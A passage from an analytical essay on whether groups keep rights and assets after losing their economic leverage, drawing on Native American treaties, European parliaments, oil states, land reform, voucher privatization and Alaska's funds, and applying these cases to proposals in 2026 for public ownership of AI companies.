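Scheve and Stasavage think these taxes fell because the argument from wartime sacrifice no longer applied, and they think modern warfare makes that argument unlikely to return. The timing fits only loosely, since Britain's top rate on earnings was still 83 per cent in 1979, nearly twenty years after the last call-up. Slower growth, mobile capital and new economic ideas also gave governments reasons to cut taxes.

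The rates were also much easier to reverse than the vote. A finance minister could lower them a little in any budget, and many voters never noticed or thought the cuts would help the economy. But the vote still worked after governments no longer needed voters as soldiers. Voters still got pensions and health care, and public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s, although the rich paid tax at much lower top rates.

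## Bargains whose weaker side later lost its power

Governments still needed their voters as workers and taxpayers after the world wars, so other bargains are a harder test of whether rights outlast leverage. Native American nations lost most of their military strength after making treaties with the United States. Many European parliaments weakened once kings could raise money and soldiers without them. Some modern rulers receive oil income that depends little on their citizens' work.

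### Treaties with Native American nations

In the 1790s the US government was short of money, had a tiny army and feared that Native nations would side with Britain or Spain. It therefore bought land from the Native nations by treaty and recognized their title to the rest. In 1791 it "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not sold. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against settlers who intruded on Native land than fight its owners, because that was fairer and cheaper.

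According to Plains Humanities, a reference site at the University of Nebraska, the balance of population shifted towards the settlers after 1812, and treaties became a means of acquiring land. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling collected nearly 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, used software to compare their wording, and placed them on a scale according to how much land and how many resources they took. As he explains in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. They changed little in 1871, which historians had pointed to as a possible turning point because Congress then took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations.

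Spirling's scale measures what each new treaty demanded, so it doesn't show that the government often broke the old ones. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. Three years later a small group of Cherokee signed the land away without their government's authority. In 1838, 47 years after the guarantee of 1791, soldiers drove out most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained, and perhaps 4,000 died.

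The Lakota had a stronger guarantee, at least on paper. Under a treaty of 1868, they could give up reservation land only if three quarters of their adult men signed. Prospectors found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. The bison were disappearing and many Lakota had come to rely on government food. Congress used this as leverage in 1876, refusing to pay for more food until they surrendered the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877, nine years after the treaty.

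Native communities in Michigan did better than those in Georgia. Federal officials pressed them to move west in 1838, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went, probably because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in Georgia. A promise that the stronger side has little to gain by breaking may survive even when nobody can enforce it.

### Treaty rights that came back

When Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, it agreed to honour about 368 treaties that the Senate had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Many went unenforced for generations, although they remained law.

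In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State signed treaties that gave up most of their land but kept their right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The state later restricted their fishing, and in the 1960s its officers arrested people who fished in protest. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught. They had been taking perhaps a twentieth. State officials and other fishermen resisted the ruling so stubbornly that Boldt's court took over much of the fishery's management. The Supreme Court largely upheld him in 1979.

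In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Creek Nation's reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma therefore had no power to prosecute Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for a crime committed on the reservation. Other courts soon applied the same reasoning to several neighbouring reservations.

These rulings are good evidence for the view that rights outlast the leverage that won them. Native Americans were less than 1 per cent of the US population in 1974 and could not have forced the country to honour its treaties. They did have votes and allies from the civil rights movement, and the federal government had sued Washington State on their behalf. But there would have been no case to bring without the old treaties.

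The courts were more generous to tribes when the country had little to lose. *McGirt* let private landowners in Oklahoma keep their land, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Lakota about $105 million for the Black Hills instead of returning them. The Lakota have refused the money. Congress can still cancel a treaty right by passing a clear enough statute. The Washington tribes waited most of a century for a remedy, and it came too late to help the people who had signed the treaties.

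### Parliaments that kings could do without

Medieval kings mostly called parliaments because they needed money. The first parliament with elected townsmen probably met in León, Spain, in 1188. In one of its early bargains, the towns paid the king not to debase the coinage for seven years, so he had to come back to them when the time was up.

Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2011), in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*, counted the years in each century when each of 32 parliaments met. The average rose to 36 years in the sixteenth century, then fell to 30 in the seventeenth and 24 in the eighteenth. Parliaments met more often in England, the Netherlands and Sweden, but less often in Spain, Portugal and France. The researchers acknowledge that the count is only a rough guide to influence, since a parliament could meet every year and achieve nothing.

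On one account, parliaments declined mainly because kings had found other sources of money and had built permanent armies. From about 1440 the French king collected a tax that needed no parliament's approval, and the national assembly did not meet between 1615 and 1789. The Danish king got part of his income from tolls on ships entering the Baltic, and he abolished his parliament in 1660. Spain's rulers had income from American silver.

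Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, fits this explanation less well than it seems to. Silver rarely supplied more than about a quarter of the crown's income, and shipments peaked in the 1590s, when the Cortes, Castile's parliament, was unusually assertive. After losing the Armada in 1588, Philip II needed a large new tax, and the 18 cities represented in the Cortes attached conditions to it. Historians such as Charles Jago and I. A. A. Thompson have therefore questioned the older view that the Cortes was helpless. It stopped meeting to vote taxes after 1664, when the crown was receiving less from silver. The crown still depended on the cities' money and needed their consent, but it found that it could ask each city council separately, so the cities lost their joint bargaining power.

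In England, Parliament's importance could closely follow the king's need for it. Between 1307 and 1508, Parliament met for 40 to 100 days a year at the start of a reign, when a new king was insecure, but for fewer than 30 days a year after he had ruled for 15 years. The chance that it would not meet at all rose from zero in his first year to about half in years 15 to 22. Van Zanden and colleagues point out that Parliament was partly responsible, because it often granted a king a tax for life. After 1688, MPs voted much of the king's money for short periods and authorized the army for only about a year at a time, so he had to keep calling them.

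### Oil before and after democracy

American silver made Spain partly a rentier state, like today's oil states. Modern data make it possible to compare countries that were democratic when resource revenue arrived with countries that were not. This also helps in judging the analogy between AI and oil in *The Intelligence Curse*.

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, studied 131 countries from 1962 to 2009. They identified each country's main export commodity, such as oil or coffee, and treated a rise in its world price as a windfall. Few countries are big enough to move world prices, so a country's politics are unlikely to have caused its windfall. Caselli and Tesei then looked for changes in each country's score on a standard scale from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

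Resource windfalls had no clear effect on democracies, but they made autocracies more autocratic, especially where some political competition remained. For example, the price of oil doubled in three years, and in 2002 Kazakhstan's president introduced a law that cut the number of legal parties from 19 to 8. Caselli and Tesei explain this with a model in which more resource income makes office more valuable and gives the ruler more to spend on keeping it.

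They estimate that a 10 per cent price rise eventually lowers a mild autocracy's score by 1.65 points and a harsher one's by 0.8. But if the price rises by 10 per cent a year for three years, they estimate that the average autocracy's score falls by only about 0.04 points in the following year. The long-run figures come from adding up small effects over many years, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its eventual size.

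*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disputes that resource income has these effects. The study used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, because oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. It found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy, and classed 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources as unaffected or better off.

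Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the 1970s. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the oil industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also object that many of the 53 countries became more democratic only because most of the world did, and that these countries made less progress than those without oil.

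Andersen and Ross seem to have the stronger argument, and when the change happened is useful evidence. Oil did little political damage while foreign companies took the profits, but much more once rulers received them.

The finding is fairly encouraging for citizens of democracies, but it is an average. Caselli and Tesei mention that Venezuela has moved between democracy and autocracy as the oil price changed. The democracies they studied, like Norway, also still needed their people.

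### Pensioners and disabled people

Retired people seem to show that a group can keep its rights without being useful. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every rich country also supports disabled and destitute people, and that no law of nature prevents such payments from continuing indefinitely. They describe an arrangement that could sustain itself among the rich. Each taxpayer pays because the others fund a legal system that punishes cheats, and the others keep funding it because they would be punished too if they stopped. This arrangement doesn't depend on whether the recipients can work. But Trammell and Ho think relying on it would be risky, since the rich could renegotiate it among themselves.

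Relatives who work, vote and serve in the army can give pensioners and disabled people some protection, but in Nazi Germany they could not stop the state from killing disabled people. The government had murdered about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941, when Hitler halted that programme, partly because families and bishops had protested. Doctors then went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Relatives would have even less influence if the state did not need them either.

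Pensions also have support from people who expect to draw one. A 40-year-old worker who votes to protect pensions is protecting her own income at 70, or earlier if she becomes disabled. The owners of AI companies would not have this reason to protect people who had lost their jobs to AI, because they would not expect to end up in the same position.

Finally, governments still need the rest of society. A ruler who stopped paying pensioners would alarm the workers who had been promised the same pensions, and those workers could strike. All three explanations hold in every rich country today, so we can't tell how long pensions would last if all three stopped holding. Pensions do show that a person can keep her rights without being useful, but not whether a whole population could.

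### Property owners who fear being next

Property owners might protect one another for a more selfish reason. In Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, asks why the other 49 US states don't divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His answer is that owners everywhere else would wonder whether they were next and would stop investing. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. (A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation doesn't explain all of that.)

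Assadi uses this to argue that AIs with property would leave human property alone, even if people no longer did any useful work. Filan objects that the AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that today's AIs will also become obsolete, so they would not want that rule. He avoids relying on the example of human retirees, because people have special norms about the old.

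The same reasoning could apply to human owners. Someone with a modest stake in AI might defend ordinary citizens' savings because a richer owner could try to take his stake next.

But the history of Native land is strong evidence against relying on this. The United States protected settlers' property unusually well while it took most of a continent from Native nations. Settlers did not worry that they would be next, because the law treated Native nations as a separate category. Owners seem to protect one another's property only when they can't be sure their own won't be taken too. Citizens' assets might therefore be safer if citizens held the same shares as the rich, in the same kinds of account, because a special citizens' account would be easier to single out.

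### When it helped to act early

The Cherokee obtained their guarantee while they were still strong, but it failed. English MPs secured their power before the king had a large permanent income, Norwegian voters secured theirs before the state had oil, and both groups kept it. The difference seems to be that the Cherokee had a promise from a government they could not vote out, whereas the MPs controlled the king's money themselves and the Norwegians could choose the government that would receive the oil revenue.

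Acting early therefore seems to help most when it gives people control over the ruler's new income before that income becomes large. It also helped the MPs and the Norwegians that, though weak, they were still useful in some other way. Of the groups here, Native nations come closest to citizens whom nobody needs, because the United States wanted their land but had little use for their work. They lost most of what the treaties had guaranteed, and recovered part of it through judges whose orders people still obeyed, in a country whose government still depended on nearly everyone else.

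## Land reform and voucher privatization: who kept the assets

Citizens who don't trust a ruler to keep paying them could ask for property now. A family with a farm or a block of shares does not depend on a monthly payment, and a ruler would attract more attention by taking the property back than by letting a payment lapse. Governments have handed assets to millions of people before, mostly as farmland and, in the 1990s, as shares in state companies.

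People have lost such assets in three ways. Suppose a government gives every adult a share worth $1,000 in the state railway. A later government can confiscate the share. The owner can sell it for $50 because she needs the money or doesn't know what it is worth. Or the managers can sell the trains to a company they own for next to nothing, leaving her share worthless, which Czechs called tunnelling. A constitutional right to property protects mainly against confiscation.

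### Farms that stayed with the farmers

After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan turned most of their tenant farmers into owners. The Japanese government, under American occupation, bought about 1.9 million hectares from landlords at prices that inflation soon made trivial, and sold the land to the people who farmed it. The share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to 10 per cent. In South Korea it fell from roughly 65 per cent to under 10, and in Taiwan from 44 to 17.

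The old owners lacked the power to take the land back. Japan's landlords faced an occupying army. Taiwan's government had just fled mainland China, so its leaders owned no estates on the island. All three governments also feared communism and wanted contented farmers.

The rules also helped former tenants keep their land. In each Japanese village, an elected committee of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers decided which plots would change hands. A 1952 law restricted sales of farmland to people who would farm it and capped holdings at about three hectares in most of the country, so a new owner who got into debt could not simply sell to his former landlord.

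In 1953 Taiwan transferred farmland from landlords to their tenants and paid the landlords partly in shares in four state companies. Many small landlords quickly sold their shares for far less than face value, while the tenants kept their fields. The tenants knew how much rice a field would produce, but few landlords could have valued a cement company. The tenants also could not sell until they had paid for the land, normally over ten years.

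Owning the land did not protect all of the income from it. Until the early 1970s, Taiwan's government made farmers trade rice for fertilizer at a rate that heavily favoured the state. This was effectively a tax that took part of the land's value while leaving farmers' legal title intact.

Farming employed nearly half of Japan's workers in 1950 and employs only about 3 per cent now, yet farm families kept their land and governments have continued to protect them from cheap imported rice. Their cooperatives were well organized, and for decades rural votes counted for more than urban ones. This is modest evidence that a group can keep an asset after its work has stopped mattering much, though Japan still needed its people in general. In South Korea, around two fifths of farmland was rented again by the 1990s, often because the owners' children had moved to the cities. Those families still owned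 the land and collected the rent.

### Land that governments took back

Guatemala began a similar reform in 1952 and gave around 600,000 hectares to about 100,000 families in 18 months. Many received only a right to use the land for life. In June 1954 a CIA-backed coup overthrew the government, and the new government returned nearly all the private land to its former owners. The recipients had held the land too briefly to build organizations that could defend it, as had the freed families whom President Johnson removed from Sherman's plots.

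Chile's governments had expropriated nearly 10 million hectares by September 1973, when Augusto Pinochet seized power. Most of the people who received this land were working it collectively and had no title to a particular plot. The dictatorship returned roughly 30 per cent of the land to its former owners. It divided another large part into family farms but withdrew most of the credit and technical help that new farmers relied on. By the early 1980s, perhaps 40 per cent of these farmers had sold their land. People therefore lost land both through confiscation and by selling it cheaply. In *Land Reform and Rural Conflict*, Albertus argues that governments need to support land reform with credit, infrastructure and farm supplies if it is to reduce rural unrest.

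Governments that redistributed land often gave recipients weak rights on purpose. More than a third of the world's countries have carried out major land reforms in the last century, affecting over a billion people, but *Property without Rights* (Albertus 2021) finds that recipients rarely got complete property rights. Authoritarian governments carried out most of the reforms and deliberately withheld those rights. *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps* (Albertus 2020) finds the same pattern in Latin America from 1920 to 2010. Governments there expropriated roughly 140 million hectares of private land between 1951 and 1990. A farmer who cannot prove he owns his land cannot borrow against it, so he depends on the government for both credit and permission to stay.

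Mexico is the largest example. Between 1917 and 1992 it created 32,000 agrarian communities, most of them ejidos, with about 3.5 million households, according to UNU-WIDER. Members could farm a plot but could not sell it, and a family permanently lost its land if too few relatives remained to work it, according to the American Economic Association. Many people therefore stayed on farms when they could have earned much more in a city. *Can a Populist Political Party Bear the Risk* describes how these rules made them dependent on the ruling party, which governed Mexico for seven decades.

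The land mostly stayed with the families, which counts in favour of the ban on sales. But the party gained leverage over them, when citizens would want a protection to reduce it. From 1992, Mexico let members obtain certificates for their plots and eventually full ownership. The same study compared communities before and after they got certificates and found that voters became more conservative. A party that depends on grateful farmers therefore has good reason to keep their rights incomplete.

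Who received land also depended on who could organize resistance. Peru's military government carried out some 15,000 expropriations between 1968 and 1980. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* finds that the government gave the land to "middle-class" rural labourers, who were best able to organize against it if they were left out. Poorer labourers, who had less leverage, did not receive as much.

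### From voucher to share

Post-communist governments could not divide a steelworks into plots like farmland, so several gave people vouchers to exchange for shares in state enterprises. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who took part in the Russian programme, describe its design in *Privatizing Russia* (1993).

The government first turned each large state enterprise into a company whose shares it owned. The workers and managers then chose how many shares they would get. In 78 per cent of companies, they chose an option that let them buy 51 per cent of the shares, with voting rights, for far less than the assets were worth. Any Russian could also collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, about five US cents, and sell it, hand it to an investment fund or take it to an auction. At auction, people handed in vouchers for the company they wanted, and the auction divided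 the shares on offer equally among those vouchers. In the first seven months, the average was 1.8 shares per voucher.

Czechoslovakia sold each adult a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages. Holders could place their points with a fund or bid for shares themselves. Svejnar and Singer (1994) describe the bidding in *Using vouchers to privatize an economy*. In the first round, every share cost the same number of points. If people asked for fewer shares in a company than were available, they got all they had asked for, and officials lowered the price of the rest for the next round. If demand exceeded supply by more than a quarter, officials returned everyone's points and raised the price. If the excess was smaller, officials filled individuals' orders in full and usually cut the funds' orders slightly. After five rounds, bidders had bought about 93 per cent of the shares.

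| | Russia, 1992–94 | Czechoslovakia, first wave, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking part | About 5 cents | About $35 |
| Participation | Almost 97 per cent of 150 million vouchers collected | 8.57 million adults, most of those eligible |
| Could people sell the voucher? | Yes | No |
| Placed with funds | About a sixth by mid-1993 | 72 per cent of points |

The Czech Republic held a second wave of voucher privatization after Czechoslovakia split. Hanousek and Kroch (1995), in *The Two Waves of Voucher Privatization in the Czech Republic*, put the book value of the assets behind each voucher book at about 35,000 crowns in the first wave and 25,000 in the second. By November 1994, more than 80 per cent of adult Czechs owned shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechs Turn Out to Buy into Industry* (1994). Boycko and colleagues count 40 million shareholders in Russia by the time its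 programme ended in July 1994.

These totals are a poor measure of control. The average Russian company sold only about 22 per cent of its shares at auction. An adviser to the reformers recalled in The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010) that managers of the large companies ended up with about a fifth of the shares and employees with some 40 per cent. In Czechoslovakia, the 13 largest funds received 56 per cent of the points placed with funds, or about two fifths of all points.

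### Empty companies

Russian investors expected the asset stripping before most of it had happened. At 1993 auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion. ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees and a lot of Moscow real estate, was worth about $16 million. Boycko and colleagues calculated that American manufacturers had a market value of about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones about $100. They thought old equipment and low productivity could explain a tenfold gap, and concluded that the remaining hundredfold gap arose because buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 per cent of what belonged to shareholders.

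The temptation is easy to calculate. If a company's managers own a fraction s of its shares and move assets worth T into their own pockets, they gain T but lose s × T as shareholders, so they come out ahead by

(1 − s) × T

Managers who own 30 per cent of a company and take $10 million from it gain $7 million, because their own shares lose $3 million. A fund manager who owns none of the fund keeps the whole $10 million. Czech funds could charge a yearly fee of 2 per cent of their assets, so an honest manager of a $10 million fund would need 50 years to earn that much. Only the threat of punishment makes honesty more profitable than taking the money, and the Czech Republic had no securities commission until 1998.

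The best-known Czech case was that of the Harvard funds, which had no connection with Harvard University. Their founder, Viktor Kožený, drew in hundreds of thousands of people by promising to pay ten times the cost of a voucher book after a year and a day. He later moved abroad, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in his absence of defrauding the funds' shareholders.

Other managers borrowed heavily in the company's name, spent the money on themselves and never meant to repay it. *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, by Cull, Matesova and Shirley, presents evidence of both this and ordinary asset stripping in privatized Czech firms. Much of the money came from banks that the state still partly owned and later had to rescue, so Czechs who had lost the value of their shares also paid for the rescues through their taxes.

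Investment funds were supposed to prevent this by watching managers on behalf of small owners. The World Bank's *Investment funds in mass privatization* (1997) called the evidence from both countries discouraging. The funds had either failed to make their companies more valuable or kept the gains, and they paid very low dividends. In Russia, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 funds with stakes in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated the companies. Boycko and colleagues had already seen managers rig shareholder votes, physically threaten challengers and refuse to record share sales in the company's register, so an outsider could pay for shares without being listed as an owner.

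Ownership also became concentrated. Kočenda, in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, found that a few owners already held much of the typical Czech company in 1996 and held still more by 1999. Poland instead used state-created funds, but Grosfeld and Hashi (2004), in *The Emergence of Large Shareholders in Mass Privatized Firms*, found that ownership there also shifted quickly and ended in a similar pattern. Concentration alone doesn't prove that small owners lost out, since some sold for a fair price. But sellers can't have got much for their shares when buyers expected the companies to be stripped of assets.

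### Could the reformers have done better?

Boycko and colleagues wanted to take companies away from politicians, who had used them to provide jobs and win votes. They never aimed to leave every Russian with a lasting income from capital. They thought a slow programme would stop altogether. Managers and workers already controlled the factories and had strong allies in parliament, so the reformers bought them off with cheap shares. The reformers made vouchers tradable partly so that large investors could assemble blocks of shares and challenge the managers. Seven investors bought 28 of the 30 per cent of ZIL offered at auction, and Boycko and colleagues counted this as a success.

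Some of the programme's critics had supported it. Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman had helped to draft Russia's company law, and in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they and Tarassova count themselves among those who had hoped the profit motive would revive the economy. They argue that rapid mass privatization leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good controls against it. Russia made matters worse by selling control of its largest companies very cheaply, mainly in the "loans for shares" deals of 1995 and 1996. A few bankers acquired oil and metal producers this way, and their wealth then helped them resist tighter rules.

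Both accounts agree that insiders took most of the value. They disagree about whether Russia had a workable alternative in 1992, and the reformers may be right that it didn't. But for citizens who want to keep an income, the critics' point matters more. The reformers wanted large private owners to discipline bad managers, but such an owner can also strip the company of its assets himself. Kocenda and Svejnar's *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization* found that in the Czech Republic, concentrated foreign ownership improved companies' performance, while domestic private owners did no better than the state.

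### Shares that Alaskans could not sell

In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by paying nearly $1 billion and transferring over 44 million acres to new corporations. Each eligible Native person alive that December became a shareholder, usually with 100 shares in a regional corporation. Nobody could sell the shares for 20 years.

Congress had reason to worry about sales. The Dawes Act of 1887 had divided reservations into individual plots that owners could eventually sell. By 1934, Native landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government took some of the lost land directly as "surplus", but owners also sold land cheaply or lost it over unpaid taxes.

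As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get the land with them. Some corporations had also lost a lot of money, and one regional corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Native organizations campaigned for a change in the law, and in late 1987 Congress passed a bill to keep the restrictions in place. According to Dolan (1988), supporters feared a veto so much that they delayed sending the bill to the White House for a time. President Reagan signed it in February 1988.

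*Public Law 100-241* (1988) keeps the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. It also lets corporations issue shares to people born after 1971 and put land and other assets into trusts for their shareholders. *ANCSA at 35* (2007), a legal review of the settlement, compares the change to the 1934 law that ended the division of reservations. None of the regional corporations has since opened its ordinary shares to outside buyers, and several have grown into large businesses that pay regular dividends.

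The extension withdrew the original settlement's assurance, noted in a document in the Reagan Library, that shareholders could sell for fair value from 1991. Some of them were poor and would have liked the cash. Shareholders who can't sell can't leave a badly run corporation, and its managers need not fear a takeover. Congress also exempted the corporations from federal securities law, which requires other large companies to disclose a good deal to their investors. Shareholders do elect the directors, though. Each region also has to share most of its timber and mineral income with the others, so bad luck or bad management in one region is less likely to leave its people with nothing.

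### Why some distributions lasted

East Asia's farmers worked their own land, so they knew what it was worth and would have noticed at once if somebody had taken the harvest. Owners of shares in AI companies would have neither advantage. Universal basic capital, which would give every citizen income-producing assets, therefore resembles the voucher schemes more than land reform, and would depend much more on controlling managers. In both voucher schemes, governments distributed the shares before they had built auditors, courts and registers strong enough to control managers.

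Secure title did most to protect people when the government changed. Guatemalans with a lifetime right to use land, and Chileans working it collectively, were easier to evict than millions of Japanese families with registered plots. The number of owners and how long they had held the land probably mattered as much as title, because a government that reverses a reform after 20 years has to evict people who have built houses and borrowed money against the land.

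Mexico and Alaska both banned sales, but the political effects were very different. A Mexican family could lose its plot by moving away and needed officials' goodwill to keep it. An Alaskan keeps her shares wherever she lives and whoever she votes for, and only the shareholders can lift the ban. A limit on sales therefore seems safest when the owners control it and it comes with no other conditions. But special rules also make an asset easier to single out, as with Native land.

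Organization helped owners only when it was independent of the people running the asset. Russian workers often held enough shares to outvote anyone, and they saw each other every day at the factory. But their managers could threaten to dismiss them, and many voted as they were told. Full automation would remove this threat because people would have no jobs at the company to lose, but it would also leave them unable to strike.

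## Giving the public a share of AI companies

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and President Donald Trump all said they wanted the American public to own part of the AI industry. But Sanders wanted the public to own half of every large AI company, while OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving away at most 5 per cent of itself. A share could replace some of the wages that people lose to AI, but it is less clear whether it could replace their leverage. That would depend partly on who held the shares.

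### From cash to shares

A government could share AI's wealth by sending everyone cash (a universal basic income) or by providing free services such as housing and food. It would pay for either by taxing companies that remained privately owned. It could instead own part of the companies through a sovereign wealth fund, or give each citizen shares (universal basic capital). Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, rank these schemes by how much control over capital they give people.

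| Scheme | Who owns the capital | How citizens can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private investors | By electing the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | By electing politicians, who can also vote the fund's shares |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens | By voting their own shares, if the shares carry votes |

At the far end of the ranking, citizens would also get switches that could shut down the equipment they owned.

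Owning shares has an advantage over taxing companies, because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company moves, while a government can only tax business within its reach. Trammell and Ho point out that citizens might have more influence through a democratic fund that votes one large block of shares than as millions of separate shareholders. Small investors in US companies vote only about 30 per cent of their shares. If citizens individually held half of an AI company and voted at that rate, while all other owners voted, citizens would cast 23 per cent of the votes.

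People could also use cash payments to buy shares for themselves. Trammell and Ho suggest that some would save too little, and that a large fund could invest more cheaply. They also worry that if a few people owned nearly all the machines, they might dominate everyone else. People who keep their shares therefore help to protect others too, but they have little reason to keep them for that purpose.

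### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax payable in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving existing shareholders' stakes. If the company later issued 10 shares to its employees, it would have to issue 10 more to the fund to keep the fund's stake at 50 per cent. The tax would cover companies that earn more than $200 million a year from advanced AI models, data centres, AI chips or robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

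Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and that paying out 5 per cent a year would give every American more than $1,000, according to Newsday. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The payments would use up nearly all of that $350 billion, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions unless the fund grew. Sanders's estimate presumably includes makers of AI chips. The People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that defends the plan, values the public's half of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI business at over $1 trillion. At 5 per cent a year, a $1 trillion fund would pay each person about $150 annually.

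It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would depend mainly on company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on each share, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Zuckerman (2026) points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have struggled to make a profit. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income.

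The bill does not guarantee those payments. It authorizes Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund each year, so Congress would still have to approve the money and could spend it on services instead of sending cheques.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allowed. With half the votes, they could block most shareholder decisions but could not impose their own. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with at most four from any one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

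Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar rules at dozens of agencies now appear legally vulnerable, although the court upheld them for the Federal Reserve's governors. The AI commission's defenders could argue that casting shareholder votes is different from regulating companies. If that argument failed, the president could dismiss commissioners at will and would in effect control half the votes in every large AI company.

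The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could instead require large majorities before an agency acts. If the AI commission needed five votes, the president's party could not act alone, though the president might fill the remaining seats with loyal independents.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called the plan "straight up confiscation of property". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sanders did not expect it to pass.

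### Offers from OpenAI and the White House

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. It had been talking to the White House for over a year about donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that Altman asked to see Sanders in June and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50 per cent. Sanders dismissed companies giving up 5 per cent of their profits as an attempt to "buy off the public".

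*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get about $6. Other companies might contribute, and OpenAI could grow a great deal, but a stake of this size would not replace anyone's wages.

Trump ordered his officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. They had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason (2026). His government had meanwhile taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, and he spoke of "a partnership with the American public" in AI. Stan reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans a stake in AI companies, and Zuckerman still described the fund as a possibility in late August. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a fund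 because a government that owned part of them would have a reason to protect them from regulation and competition.

### Fifty years of Alaska's fund

Alaska has had a public fund long enough to show how well a government can keep its promises about one. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues in a Permanent Fund. The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026). Politicians cannot spend the principal (the permanent savings) without another constitutional amendment, but they can spend the income. The state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982.

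Alaska law sets a formula for the Permanent Fund dividend. Officials take 21 per cent of the fund's total income over the past five years and divide half of that among eligible residents. The legislature followed this formula in 2016 and approved about $1.36 billion, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, so each eligible resident got $1,022.

One sitting and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. The legislature has to approve the payment each year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula.

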